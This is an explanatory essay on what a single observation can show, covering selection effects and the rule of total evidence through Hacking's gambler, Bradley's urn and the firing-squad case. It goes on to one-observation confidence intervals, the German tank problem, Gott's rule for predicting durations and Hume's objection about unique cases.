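| A woman enters a raffle for concert tickets | wins: 5 | does not win: 3 |
| A man goes fishing | very large fish: 18.5 | only fish too small to keep: 3 |
| A man buys a guitar at a yard sale | worth a lot of money: 10 | out of tune: 2 |
| A man pets a stranger's dog | dog bites: 15 | dog is friendly: 5.5 |
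| A man takes a train | three hours late: 7 | five minutes late: 10 |
| A man sits down in a restaurant | near a friend he hasn't seen recently: 3 | near a window: 5 |

The train and restaurant stories showed the opposite pattern. People may have pictured a commuter when the train was five minutes late and an occasional traveller when it was three hours late. In another story, a man ate undercooked meat, and participants' median estimate of earlier occasions was 0 if he got sick and 3 if he didn't. That fits the general pattern better than it seems to, because participants rated getting sick as the more likely result.

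Some of the higher estimates are reasonable. An experienced angler probably is more likely to land a very large fish, and someone who has bought many guitars is more likely to spot a valuable one. In those stories, earlier tries raise the chance of success this time, so a success is some evidence of practice.

The lottery, soda and raffle stories are fairer tests because practice doesn't improve the chance of winning. Oppenheimer and Monin suspect that if two of your neighbours played the lottery yesterday and one of them won, you would guess that the winner had been playing for ten years and wasn't the one playing for the first time. If they bought one ticket each, they had the same chance.

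## Does it matter how you came to see the outcome?

If a neighbour wins the lottery, you will probably hear about it, but people seldom mention their losing tickets. Winners therefore make up a far larger share of the players you hear about than of all the players on the street. Statisticians call this a selection effect, which occurs when the way you gather evidence lets you observe only some of the outcomes.

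The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave a well-known example in 1939. You fish in a lake with a net, and every fish you catch is longer than six inches. Anything smaller can slip through the holes, so a lake that was mostly minnows would have given you the same sort of catch. The catch is therefore very weak evidence that the lake has no smaller fish.

Hacking's gambler had no such filter, since the dice could have shown anything. Bradley (2009) argues in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that this is why the gambler was wrong to infer a long night. Bradley calls a selection procedure random if it gives every member of a population the same chance of selection, and biased if it selects only members with a certain property. If the gambler could have seen only double sixes, the same roll might have been good evidence of many other rolls.

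### Jane and the dice

The philosopher P. J. McGrath answered Hacking in 1988 with a story about a gambler who takes a nap, which White later retold with a sleeper called Jane. In White's version, some players roll a pair of dice, perhaps once and perhaps many times. They wake Jane as soon as they roll a double six, and otherwise let her sleep. Jane wakes and infers that there have probably been several rolls.

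Jane is right, because when she wakes she learns what the gambler learned from the truthful waiter, that somebody rolled a double six tonight. If the players had planned either one roll or up to a hundred, the likelihood ratio in favour of the hundred is again about 34.

McGrath thought Jane could also estimate the number of rolls at about twenty-five, the smallest number that makes a double six more likely than not. White pointed out that this assumes the players would keep rolling until they got a double six. If Jane knows they would, she was bound to wake eventually, so she learns nothing from waking and could have made the same estimate before her nap. If she knows they would have stopped after ten rolls, her best estimate on waking is only about five.

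Jane's reasoning is just as good if the rolls happen at the same moment instead of one after another, with an unknown number of players each rolling once and somebody waking her if any of them gets a double six.

White then changed one detail. Jane is now one of an unknown number of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls a pair of dice once. A sleeper wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Jane can still see only a double six, but her chance of waking is 1 in 36 whether she is alone or one of a thousand sleepers, so when she wakes, she has no reason to think there are others.

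Bradley adds a case in which Jane also depends on her own partner but does get evidence of many rolls. Scaled down from his million people to a hundred, the case assigns each person to a different possible roll. If there is to be one roll, the organisers fetch only the person assigned to it, and if there are to be a hundred, they fetch everybody. Jane finds herself in the laboratory, falls asleep and wakes to a double six. Being fetched is strong evidence for a hundred rolls, because it was a hundred times as likely if there were to be a hundred rolls as if there were to be one. She had this evidence before she fell asleep, and the double six adds nothing to it. In White's version she already knew that she was taking part.

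The table gives the average number of nights on which Jane would see a double six, out of 3,600 imagined nights with a single roll and 3,600 with a hundred rolls.

| How Jane comes to see a double six | Nights with one roll | Nights with a hundred rolls | Likelihood ratio for a hundred rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks in on one roll, like Hacking's gambler | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Somebody wakes her if any roll is a double six | 100 | 3,385 | 34 |
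| She wakes only if her own partner rolls one | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| The organisers fetch her, and her partner rolls one | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Jane sees the same thing in every row, a double six on one particular pair of dice. Hacking thought the gambler's mistake was to ignore that the double six came on this particular roll. Bradley disagrees, because if Jane wakes at any double six, she also sees a particular roll and could name it, yet she still has evidence of a long night.

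### One urn or two

Bradley makes the same point with an urn, so there is no question of who could have been watching. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts one ball in the urn for heads or two for tails. They toss the coin again for each ball to decide whether it is small or large. They then open a hole that is too narrow for a large ball but will release one small ball if the urn contains any, and a small ball drops out.

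P(small ball drops out | two balls) = 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾

P(small ball drops out | one ball) = ½

The likelihood ratio is 3 to 2 in favour of two balls. If someone repeats the procedure 80 times, on average 40 urns will have one ball, and 20 of these will release a small ball. The other 40 will have two balls, and 30 of these will release a small ball. So when a small ball appears, the probability that the urn had two balls is 60 per cent.

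The small ball is informative because no ball might have come out. If the hole opens and nothing drops out, that favours one ball in the urn over two by 2 to 1. If the hole is wide enough for either size, a ball always comes out, and it is small half the time whether the urn holds one ball or two, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

If each ball has a chance b of being small instead of an even chance, the ratio in favour of two balls with the narrow hole is

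[1 − (1 − b)²] / b = 2 − b

For a chance of 1 in 36, the ratio is 1.97. It is always below 2, because a second ball less than doubles the chance that a small one is there to drop out. If the coin had decided between one ball and a thousand, the ratio could come close to a thousand, provided small balls were rare enough.

Bradley notes in a footnote that a biased procedure does not always favour the larger number of balls. Imagine a device that picks one ball from the urn at random and shows it to you only if it is small. The procedure is biased by his definition because you could never see a large ball. But the chance of seeing a small ball is 1/2 whether the urn holds one ball or two, so the ratio is 1. Bradley sets this device aside as an implausible model of how we come to observe our universe, which is his main interest. Still, it shows that hiding the failures is not enough to make a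 success evidence of many tries. The extra tries must also have had a chance of producing the success you saw, as they do when every ball in the urn can reach the hole.

Landsman (2015), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, accepts Bradley's arithmetic but thinks he set up the urn example wrongly. In Landsman's version, tails leads to two urns with one ball each, instead of one urn with two. Friederich explains that you have access to a single fixed urn and can still only see a small ball. The chance that your urn releases one is 1/2 whether or not there is a second urn. The ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the Jane who depends on her own partner.

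According to Friederich, the two versions differ in whether you could have seen a different ball. Bradley's urn is the right model if you could have, and Landsman's is the right model if you could not. Philosophers disagree about the equivalent question in the debate about the universe, which is whether we may reason as if we could have lived in a different one.

With real urns and dice, someone can usually settle the matter by looking at the apparatus. If you can't, you can weight each set-up by how probable you think it is. If you think the two are equally probable, the chance of seeing a small ball when there are two balls is the average of 3/4 and 1/2, which is 5/8. The chance with a single ball is 1/2, so the ratio is 5 to 4.

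### Why the weaker fact doesn't help

Someone looking at a small ball from Landsman's urn breaks the rule of total evidence if they argue only that at least one urn has a small ball, and that this is more probable if there are two urns. They leave out something they know, which is that the small ball came from this urn. The gambler who reasons from "some roll" makes the same mistake.

White defended the rule mainly with examples, such as the sick feeling that was no evidence of Adam's drinking. Draper, Draper and Pust (2007), in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes*, supply the general reason. Let S be the stronger fact and W a weaker one that follows from it. Then

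P(S | H₁) / P(S | H₂) = [P(W | H₁) / P(W | H₂)] × [P(S | W, H₁) / P(S | W, H₂)]

The last factor is the effect of learning S once you already know W. If S alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and W favours H₁ by some amount, then learning S after W must favour H₂ by the same amount.

For Landsman's urns, "some urn has a small ball" favours two urns over one by 3/4 to 1/2, or 3 to 2. If some urn has a small ball and there is only one urn, yours is certain to have it. If there are two urns, three equally likely arrangements have at least one small ball, and your urn has a small ball in two of the three, so the probability is 2/3. The two factors multiply to 3/2 × 2/3 = 1, so learning that your own urn has a small ball favours neither hypothesis. Draper and colleagues obtain the same figures for one universe against two, when each universe has an even chance of being fit for life.

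The same reasoning applies to the sick feeling. Suppose only you and Adam slept in the room, and you wake up sick one morning in ten whatever he does. Adam wakes up sick nine times in ten after drinking and one time in ten otherwise. The chance that at least one of you feels sick is 91 per cent if he drank and 19 per cent if he didn't, so learning that somebody feels sick multiplies the odds that he drank by about 4.8. But if somebody feels sick, the chance that you do is about 11 per cent if Adam drank and 53 per cent if he didn't. Learning that you feel sick therefore divides the odds by the same 4.8 and returns them to where they started.

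The philosophers Neil Manson and Michael Thrush thought they had a case in which the rule of total evidence prevents a good inference. In their example, you want to know how many uranium atoms a sample contains. Your Geiger counter is broken, but you have an oracle who knows every uranium atom by name. After an hour, the oracle reports that exactly one atom has decayed, and that it was Fred. You could normally estimate the number of atoms from one decay in an hour and the half-life of uranium. But Fred was no more likely to decay if the sample contained other atoms, so Manson and Thrush argued that the rule would prevent the estimate.

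Draper and colleagues reply that, besides learning that Fred decayed, you learned that no other atom did and that Fred was in the sample, which is much more probable if the sample has many atoms. Given that exactly one atom decayed, it is equally likely to be Fred whether there are many atoms or only one. The last factor in the equation is therefore 1, so the oracle's full report supports the same estimate as "one atom decayed".

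They then change the story so that the name does matter. If you already knew that Fred was in the sample, and the oracle told you only that Fred had decayed, you would have no evidence about other atoms. The rule gives the right answer in this case too.

### Epstein's proposal

Epstein (2017), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that philosophers should give up the rule of total evidence for cases like these. He returns to the case in which Jane is woken if any player rolls a double six. White had said that Jane has no evidence about a particular roll, because she knows only that somebody woke her. Epstein replies that she can invent a name for the player whose roll woke her, say Asha, and so knows that Asha rolled a double six. Asha had a 1 in 36 chance of doing that however many other people were playing. If Jane must use her most specific evidence,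 then making up a name apparently removes her reason to believe that there are many players.

His other example is a lake that contains either mostly large fish or mostly small ones. You put in a net that catches one fish, and it is large. That is surely evidence that most of the fish are large. But you can name this fish Asha too, and you were no more likely to catch Asha if the other fish were mostly large than if they were mostly small.

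Epstein's solution is the Predesignation Requirement, under which you describe an outcome only in terms that were available before you saw it. You could have thought of "a large fish" in advance, but not of Asha. If you had caught a different large fish, Byram, you would have divided the outcomes into catching Byram and not catching Byram. If you fit the description to each catch in this way, no catch can count as evidence. Epstein compares this with the familiar mistake of making up a hypothesis after seeing the data, except that fitting the description to the catch hides real evidence instead of creating the appearance of it.

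The requirement also explains why Jane should use the specific fact when her waking depends on her own partner. Before she went to sleep, she knew who she was and that only her partner's dice could wake her. Epstein imagines her the night before, trying to take comfort in the possibility of many other sleepers. More sleepers would make it more likely that someone wakes, but would not raise her own chance of waking.

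The journal that published Epstein's paper later published two replies. Draper (2020), in *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that neither example counts against the rule on at least one very natural reading of it. Barrett and Sober (2020), in *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, focus on the example they find most interesting and conclude that Epstein analysed it wrongly.

The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose that the players come from a club with a hundred members, and that either one member picked at random rolls or all hundred do. A player who rolled a double six wakes Jane, and if there are several, they draw lots to decide who does it. Jane reads the name Asha on the player's badge. The chance that Asha would wake her was 1/36 × 1/100 with one player. With a hundred players it was 0.94 × 1/100, because the chance that at least one of them rolls a double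 six is 94 per cent. Learning the name divides both probabilities by a hundred, so their ratio is still 34. Epstein's figure of 1 in 36 on both sides is right only if Asha was certain to be playing, and Jane didn't know that.

Numbered tags do the same for the fish. A lake has 100 tagged fish, either 90 large and 10 small or 10 large and 90 small, and you don't know which numbers are on the large ones. You catch number 57, and it is large. The probability of that catch was 1/100 × 0.9 if most of the fish are large and 1/100 × 0.1 if most are small. The 1/100 cancels, so the catch favours mostly large fish by 9 to 1, just as it would without the number. Epstein's description, "you caught Asha", leaves out that Asha turned out to be large.

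If you had already known that number 57 was a large fish in this lake, you would have had a 1 in 100 chance of catching it in either case, so you would have learned nothing from catching it. You did pull out a large fish, but if most of the fish were large, you would probably have caught a large one you didn't already know about.

Epstein had anticipated part of this reply. Draper and colleagues, and the philosopher Cory Juhl, had argued about similar cases that a particular individual is more likely to exist if there are many of its kind. Epstein answered that Asha's existence depends on her parents and not on how many other large fish there are. To think otherwise, he wrote, we would have to imagine God choosing which fish to create from a stock of possible ones. He has a fair point about what causes a fish to be born, but the probability you need here measures what you should have expected,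 given what you knew. Someone who has never heard of Asha or her parents has more reason to expect a large fish with her markings in a lake full of large fish. Using tags avoids this argument because all hundred fish exist either way.

Following Epstein's requirement could also lead you to discard good evidence. Suppose a small ball drops out of Bradley's urn with "one of two" printed on it, and it had never occurred to you that the balls might carry writing. If you took the requirement literally, you would ignore the message because you couldn't have described it in advance, even though it nearly settles the question.

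### The prisoner who survives

A selection effect can also seem to destroy evidence of rigging. In a story from the philosopher John Leslie, a firing squad of fifty marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner suspects that they missed on purpose.

Fifty misses are not independent, because fog or a bad batch of ammunition could spoil every shot. So suppose a squad trying to kill the prisoner misses with every shot once in 10,000 executions, and one execution in 1,000 is a sham in which everyone misses on purpose. The prisoner's survival is then 10,000 times as likely in a sham as in a real execution, which raises the odds of a sham from 1:999 to about 10:1.

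Elliott Sober argued in 2003 that the prisoner has no such evidence. The prisoner could not have observed being dead. Sober therefore thought that we should compare the hypotheses on the assumption that the prisoner is alive to observe anything:

P(prisoner observes surviving | sham, prisoner is alive to observe) = 1

P(prisoner observes surviving | real execution, prisoner is alive to observe) = 1

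The ratio is 1, so on this view the prisoner should still think that the execution was almost certainly real. The reasoning follows Eddington's example, with the prisoner's own death in place of the holes in the net. Bradley notes that the same reasoning would also mean that survival is no evidence that the guns jammed or were loaded with blanks, and finds this highly implausible.

Leslie had told the story in the 1980s to show why the prisoner shouldn't be satisfied with the thought that, if the squad had not missed, he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why they missed.

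The analogy with the net fails because the fisherman would have caught long fish from either lake, whereas the prisoner, before the shots, could expect to survive only if the execution was a sham. If it was real, the prisoner would almost certainly have died and observed nothing. This matters even though survival was the only outcome the prisoner could have observed. In the same way, only a small ball could come through the narrow hole in Bradley's urn, but often no ball would.

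In ten million executions with these frequencies, there would be 10,000 shams and about 1,000 lucky escapes. None of the roughly 11,000 survivors could have observed their own death, yet about ten in eleven would have survived because of a sham. A survivor who followed Sober's advice and bet heavily on having had a real execution would usually lose.

The argument also doesn't depend on the prisoner having been there beforehand to make a prediction. Imagine a woman who reads in an old diary that her grandfather survived a firing squad before he had any children. She would not exist if the marksmen had hit him, so she could not have read that they killed him. She should still suspect that the execution was a sham, since most people with such a grandfather descend from a man whose squad missed on purpose.

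In *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005), the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argues that Sober's view would force him to reject plainly correct inferences in everyday cases. For example, a patient takes an untried drug for a disease that kills 99 in 100 untreated people, and recovers. On Sober's view, the doctor has strong evidence that the drug works, because the doctor could have watched the patient die. But the patient could not have observed their own death, so they would have no evidence at all, even though both know the same facts.

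Weisberg traces the error to confusion about what to treat as background information. Sober's calculation assumes from the start that the prisoner is alive after the shots, but that is what the prisoner has just learned. If you treat a piece of evidence as background before comparing two hypotheses, it supports neither, because it is then certain on both.

This difficulty is a general one, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Once you know something, its probability for you is 1, so Bayes' theorem seems to give it no further weight. Bradley follows the philosopher Bradley Monton in treating Sober's objection as an instance of this problem. The usual remedy is to ask how probable the outcome would have been for you if you hadn't known it. The prisoner would ask how probable survival was just before the order to fire. Bradley also reports that Sober later changed his mind.

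The prisoner's survival isn't evidence that many other executions took place that day. Landsman notes that a given prisoner's chance of surviving doesn't depend on who else is facing a squad, just as Jane's chance of waking didn't depend on the other sleepers. He adds, following the philosopher Hugh Mellor, that learning about successful executions elsewhere makes this survival more puzzling, because it shows that the marksmen usually hit. An accidental miss is then less probable, so the likelihood ratio favors a sham more strongly.

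The prisoner can learn more from surviving than someone who only reads about it. Suppose that this country either never stages sham executions or makes one execution in 1,000 a sham, and nobody knows which. For the prisoner, surviving is about eleven times as probable if shams occur, because the chance is then about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. A newspaper reader, however, knows that there have been ten million executions and that the paper would have reported any survivor. With that many executions, some prisoner was practically certain to survive by luck even if every squad was trying to kill. The headline "Prisoner survives firing squad" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for the reader, who learns almost nothing from it about whether shams occur.

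## Can one measurement reveal the distribution it came from?

In October 2017 astronomers discovered 'Oumuamua, the first confirmed visitor to the Solar System from interstellar space. Before the Sun's gravity sped it up, it was moving at 26.4 kilometres per second relative to the Sun. If you had to estimate the average speed of all such objects from this one, you might guess 26.4 kilometres per second. How far off that guess could be depends on how much the speeds vary.

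It seems impossible to learn anything about that variation from one value. Statisticians usually measure it by the standard deviation, which they calculate from the distances between the values and their average. A single value is its own average, so the only distance is zero. The formula also divides by the number of values minus one, which is zero too, so the result is undefined.

The usual confidence interval for an average has the same problem. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in at least a stated share of uses, most often 95 per cent. With one value, the usual interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

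### An interval from one value

Rodríguez, in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*, calls this supposed impossibility part of the "folklore" of statistics and shows that it is false. Suppose the values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and you know neither. You observe one value, x. The interval

x ± 9.68 × |x|

where |x| is the size of x without its sign, contains μ at least 95 per cent of the time. If x is 10, the interval runs from −86.8 to 106.8.

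Abbott and Rosenblatt first documented such intervals in 1962, according to *Constructing and extending n=1 Bayesian confidence intervals for location parameters* (Gerard, 2026). The engineer Robert Machol published a version in 1964, and a year later the statistician Charles Stein presented one to a class at Stanford as "an amusing problem", as Portnoy (2019) recalls in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*. Later extensions had appeared only in engineering journals when Edelman (1990) wrote *A Confidence Interval for the Center of an Unknown Unimodal Distribution*, so many statisticians may not have known of them.

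The proof looks at when the interval fails. It misses μ when x is more than 9.68 times as far from μ as it is from zero. If μ is positive, solving for x gives

−μ/8.68 < x < μ/10.68

So the method fails only when x lands close to zero compared with μ. If μ is 10, for example, x has to fall between −1.15 and 0.94. When σ is small, x almost never strays that far from 10. When σ is very large, x could land almost anywhere, so it seldom hits such a narrow band. The chance of a miss is

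P(miss) = Φ(1.115 × μ/σ) − Φ(0.906 × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. For a mean of 10, this gives:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the interval misses the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

With the factor 9.68, the chance of a miss is largest, at 5 per cent, when σ is about as large as μ. You don't need to know σ, because every other value gives a smaller chance.

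### The choice of origin

Because 9.68 × |x| is always larger than |x|, the interval always contains zero. This method therefore can't show that the mean differs from zero, however large x is. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) notes that all known intervals of this kind contain zero, or some other fixed number, whatever the observation.

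That other number is an origin, a, which can be any value you choose before seeing x. The interval is then x ± 9.68 × |x − a|. If you measure a temperature of 10 °C and use zero Celsius as the origin, the interval runs from −86.8 to 106.8 °C. The same reading is 50 °F, and with zero Fahrenheit as the origin the interval is −434 to 534 °F, or about −259 to 279 °C. Both methods cover the mean at least 95 per cent of the time, although they give very different ranges for the same reading.

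The guarantee fails if someone chooses the origin after seeing the reading. Someone who saw a reading of 10 and then picked 9.9 as the origin would get an interval from about 9.0 to 11.0, and could make it as short as they liked by picking a number even closer to 10. Someone who turns over a card and only then proposes that the deck was rigged to produce it makes a similar mistake.

Rodríguez shows that the best origin is your best guess at the mean before the measurement, since that choice makes the interval shortest on average. Gerard applies this to 'Oumuamua. Eight months before its discovery, astronomers had predicted that interstellar objects would have an average speed of 25 kilometres per second. Gerard used 25 as the origin, in a slightly different interval centred halfway between the origin and the observation, and obtained a range of 12.2 to 39.2. With an origin of zero, the same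 method would have given about −242 to 268. Nearly all the precision came from the astronomers' prediction. By 2026 astronomers had confirmed two more interstellar objects, and the average speed of the three was 38.9, just inside Gerard's range.

The 95 per cent applies to the method over many uses, and an individual interval can deserve less trust. The interval misses the mean only when x lands near the origin, which is also when the interval is shortest. If the origin is zero and you observe 0.5, the interval runs from about −4.3 to 5.3. Anyone with good reason to expect a mean of about 10 should suspect that this interval has missed it.

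### Other shapes, and the spread itself

The method doesn't require an exactly normal distribution. Rodríguez reports a version by the statistician Herbert Robbins for any distribution that is symmetric and has a single peak. The interval x ± t|x| misses the distribution's centre with probability at most 1/(t + 1). For 95 per cent confidence, t must be 19, so an observation of 10 gives a range from −180 to 200.

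Rodríguez offers readers a game based on t = 9, which guarantees at least 90 per cent coverage. You choose any such distribution and any centre, changing them each round if you like, and a computer draws one value, x. Rodríguez wins a dollar if x ± 9|x| covers the centre, and you win five dollars if it doesn't. Whatever you choose, Rodríguez gains at least 40 cents a round on average.

One value also puts an upper limit on the spread. For a normal distribution, σ is less than 17|x| at least 95 per cent of the time. σ exceeds 17|x| only when x lands within σ/17 of zero, which happens less than 5 per cent of the time whatever the mean is. An observation of 10 gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 170.

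There is no matching lower limit without further knowledge, because a process with no spread that always produced 10 would have given the same observation. If you know that the mean is no more than 3.3 standard deviations from zero, you can add a lower limit of |x|/5, which is 2 here.

### How many tanks are there?

A normal distribution has two unknowns, its mean and its spread. One value is more useful when there is only one unknown. During the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. For June 1940, this method gave 169 tanks a month, while conventional intelligence gave 1,000, according to *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026). After the war, German records showed that the true figure was 122.

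The Allies had many serial numbers, but you can estimate the total from one. Suppose an army has numbered its tanks from 1 to an unknown total N, and you are equally likely to see any of them. If you see number 60, the chance of seeing it was 1/N if N is at least 60, and zero otherwise. This rules out totals below 60 and favours a total of 60 over 600 by 10 to 1.

The total that makes the observation most probable is 60 itself, but that is usually too low, since you would have to have seen the last tank. The average serial number is (N + 1)/2, so if m is the number you see, the estimate

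2m − 1

is right on average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. For tank 60 it gives 119. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, derive the general formula for k tanks with highest number m, which is m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off. If there are 100 tanks, the estimate from one tank is equally likely to be any odd number from 1 to 199, and it falls within 20 per cent of the truth only one time in five.

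If the tank you saw is numbered m, then 20m is a 95 per cent upper bound on the total. The total can exceed 20m only if that tank was among the first 5 per cent, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent. If you see tank 60, the total is certainly at least 60, and the 95 per cent upper bound is 1,200.

Calculating the probability of each total requires a prior, and with only one tank the choice of prior strongly affects the result. If you start by treating every total up to 1,000 as equally probable and then see tank 60, the median is about 244, meaning the true total is as likely to be above 244 as below it. If you had allowed totals up to 10,000, the median would be about 771. With two tanks, the higher of which is number 60, increasing the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the median only from about 112 to 118.

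All these figures depend on how the tanks were numbered. According to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023), the gearboxes on captured tanks were numbered in an unbroken sequence, but the makers divided chassis numbers into blocks for different models, with gaps between them. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) explains that blocks could also be incomplete, because manufacturers received serial numbers in batches of 100 and did not always use them all. Suppose a block starts at 50,001 and you capture chassis 50,060. You can treat this as tank 60 if you know where the block starts, but if you assume that numbering started at 1, you will estimate that there are 100,119 tanks.

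The estimate also fails if some tanks are more likely to be captured than others. If an army has 200 tanks but has sent only the first 100 to the front, a captured tank gives an estimate of 100 on average. Capturing more tanks at the front would make you more confident in the wrong answer.

### Gott's rule for how long things last

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used similar reasoning to predict how long something will last from its present age. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As Gott (1997) recounts in *A grim reckoning*, he knew little about East-West relations but assumed that he had come at a random moment in the wall's life. He therefore had a 50 per cent chance of having come during the middle half of it. If a quarter of the wall's life had passed, it would stand for another 24 years, and if three quarters had passed, it would stand for another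 two years and eight months. Gott told a friend there was a 50 per cent chance that the wall's remaining life would fall between those two figures. It came down 20 years later.

Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the idea that your position is probably not special. In general, the chance that something will last at least Y times as long again as it already has is

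P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

There is a 95 per cent chance that the future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For the Berlin Wall in 1969, that meant between about two and a half months and 312 more years. For the human species, which Gott took to be 200,000 years old, it means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day the 1993 paper appeared. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the 95 per cent range. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days and ran for another 765. Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that in a later test on 313 world leaders in power on the same day, the range was right 94.55 per cent of the time, with one case still undecided.

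### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks these successes are unimpressive because the range is so wide. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he looks instead at what the rule implies about very long lifetimes. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it a 1 in 20 chance of lasting more than another 2,337 years. The rule would give a woman turning 50 an even chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150.

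In 1999 Caves offered Gott bets on six dogs, all over ten years old, from a list of 24 belonging to people in the physics department. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each dog, Caves offered to bet 1,000 dollars that it would not, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six dogs had died by the time Caves (2008) returned to the subject in *Predicting future duration from present age*, and Caves would have won every bet.

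Gott's rule holds for the list as a whole. If you pick a dog without regard to age, there is about an even chance that it is in the first half of its life. But this is an average over puppies, nearly all of which will live to more than twice their present age, and old dogs, almost none of which will. Once you know that a dog is twelve, the average no longer applies to it. The rule's success with 313 world leaders is limited in the same way, because a range that is right 95 per cent of the time overall can be much less reliable for leaders who have just taken office or have ruled for decades.

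Caves also argues that Gott misjudged how much you learn from the wall's age. Suppose you think a wall of this kind is equally likely to last 10 years or 100. At a random moment in history, you are ten times as likely to find the 100-year wall standing. But a standing 10-year wall is ten times as likely as a standing 100-year wall to be exactly eight years old. These factors cancel, so the odds are still even. You have learned from the age only that the wall lasts at least eight years.

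On this analysis, your forecast depends on what you already believed about how long walls last. Gott's rule follows only if you believed that doubling a length of time halves the chance that something lasts at least that long. Caves accepts this assumption for a process with "no identifiable time scales", but thinks most of Gott's examples have such time scales. Political institutions, for instance, depend on people whose careers last a few decades.

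The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, think Caves was uncharitable, because Gott never meant the rule to override what you know about a process. They imagine a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about geysers. According to signs in the park, one geyser has been shooting for ten minutes and another for years. Most of us would expect the second to continue for longer, and would be amazed to see it stop as we arrived. Caves's own calculation supports this expectation, since a visitor with no idea how long geysers last should rule out short lifetimes for the second geyser but not for the first.

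Elliott Sober objects that arriving at a random moment is itself an empirical claim, so someone without data should collect some instead of applying the rule. For all the visitor knows, most geysers last only slightly longer than the old one has. Monton and Kierland reply that data are not always available and that you may use the rule until they are.

I think the geyser example shows that age can be evidence when you know nothing else, but it is weak support for Gott's exact percentages, which would change under a different vague prior. The example also has little bearing on the Berlin Wall, because Gott knew more about governments than the visitor knows about geysers.

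Observing when something ends gives only weak evidence about such a forecast. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. Caves calculates that the rule gave the team a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005, compared with 26 per cent if every team had an equal chance each year. The White Sox won in 2005, which favours the equal-chance model by only about 2.6 to 1.

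### Assumptions that one value can't test

The single-value interval, the tank estimate and Gott's rule each rely on an assumption that you can't check against the one value you have. The interval assumes a shape for the distribution. You can fit a normal curve to any single value because you are free to choose the curve's mean and spread. You could also fit a flat distribution or one with two peaks, just as one head is compatible with almost any bias in a coin.

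More observations can raise doubts about the shape of the distribution. The third interstellar object, ATLAS, had a speed of 58.0 kilometres per second. Gerard calculated that a model based only on 'Oumuamua and the earlier prediction gave about a 2.5 per cent chance of a speed at least that extreme. ATLAS may come from a different population of stars, or the speeds may not follow a normal distribution. 'Oumuamua's speed of 26.4 kilometres per second could not have suggested either possibility on its own.

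Estimates based on a single tank or geyser assume that you came across it at random. Gott himself makes an exception for a friend's wedding, where you can't use his rule to predict how long the marriage will last because you are there to see it begin. Suppose a tourist wanders into the same church and learns that the couple have been married for ten minutes. The tourist and the guest both know how long the couple have been married, but only the tourist could claim to have arrived at a random moment, and neither could tell this from the ten minutes alone. Even the tourist would do better to look up how long marriages usually last.

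## What if there is nothing to compare the single case with?

The tourist in the church can look up how long marriages last because millions of other couples have married, but nobody can look up how universes usually turn out. The Scottish philosopher David Hume based an objection on this in his *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, after his death.

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the world is like a great machine and must therefore have a maker with something like a human mind. Philo, the sceptic, replies that we infer a builder from a house because we have seen builders put up houses. Nobody has any "experience of the origin of worlds", he says, and he doesn't see how experience can guide us about something that has no parallel.

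Philo thinks such inferences get weaker as the new case becomes less like the old ones. If you have seen blood circulate in several people, you can be sure it circulates in the next person. If you have seen it only in frogs and fishes, you have good reason to expect it in people but can't be certain. Some people inferred from the circulation of blood in animals that sap circulates in plants, and better experiments proved them wrong. Philo thinks the universe is far less like a house than a plant is like an animal.

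Cleanthes objects that by this standard astronomers couldn't claim that the Earth moves, since they have no other earths to watch. Philo answers that the moon, Venus and the other planets are all comparable bodies, and that Galileo took care to show how closely the moon resembles the Earth.

Cleanthes later gives a better reply. Suppose that a voice much louder than any human's spoke from the clouds to every nation at once, each in its own language. Nobody has ever heard such a voice, but we would all conclude that an intelligent being was speaking.

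We would be right, because we can estimate both sides of the likelihood ratio. People often produce sentences, and nobody has ever heard the wind produce one. Although the voice would be unique, its possible causes would be familiar. With the universe, we would need to know how likely conditions fit for life would be if nobody chose them, and we have never watched unchosen conditions arise. Philo says that, for all we can tell without experience, matter may contain the source of its own order.

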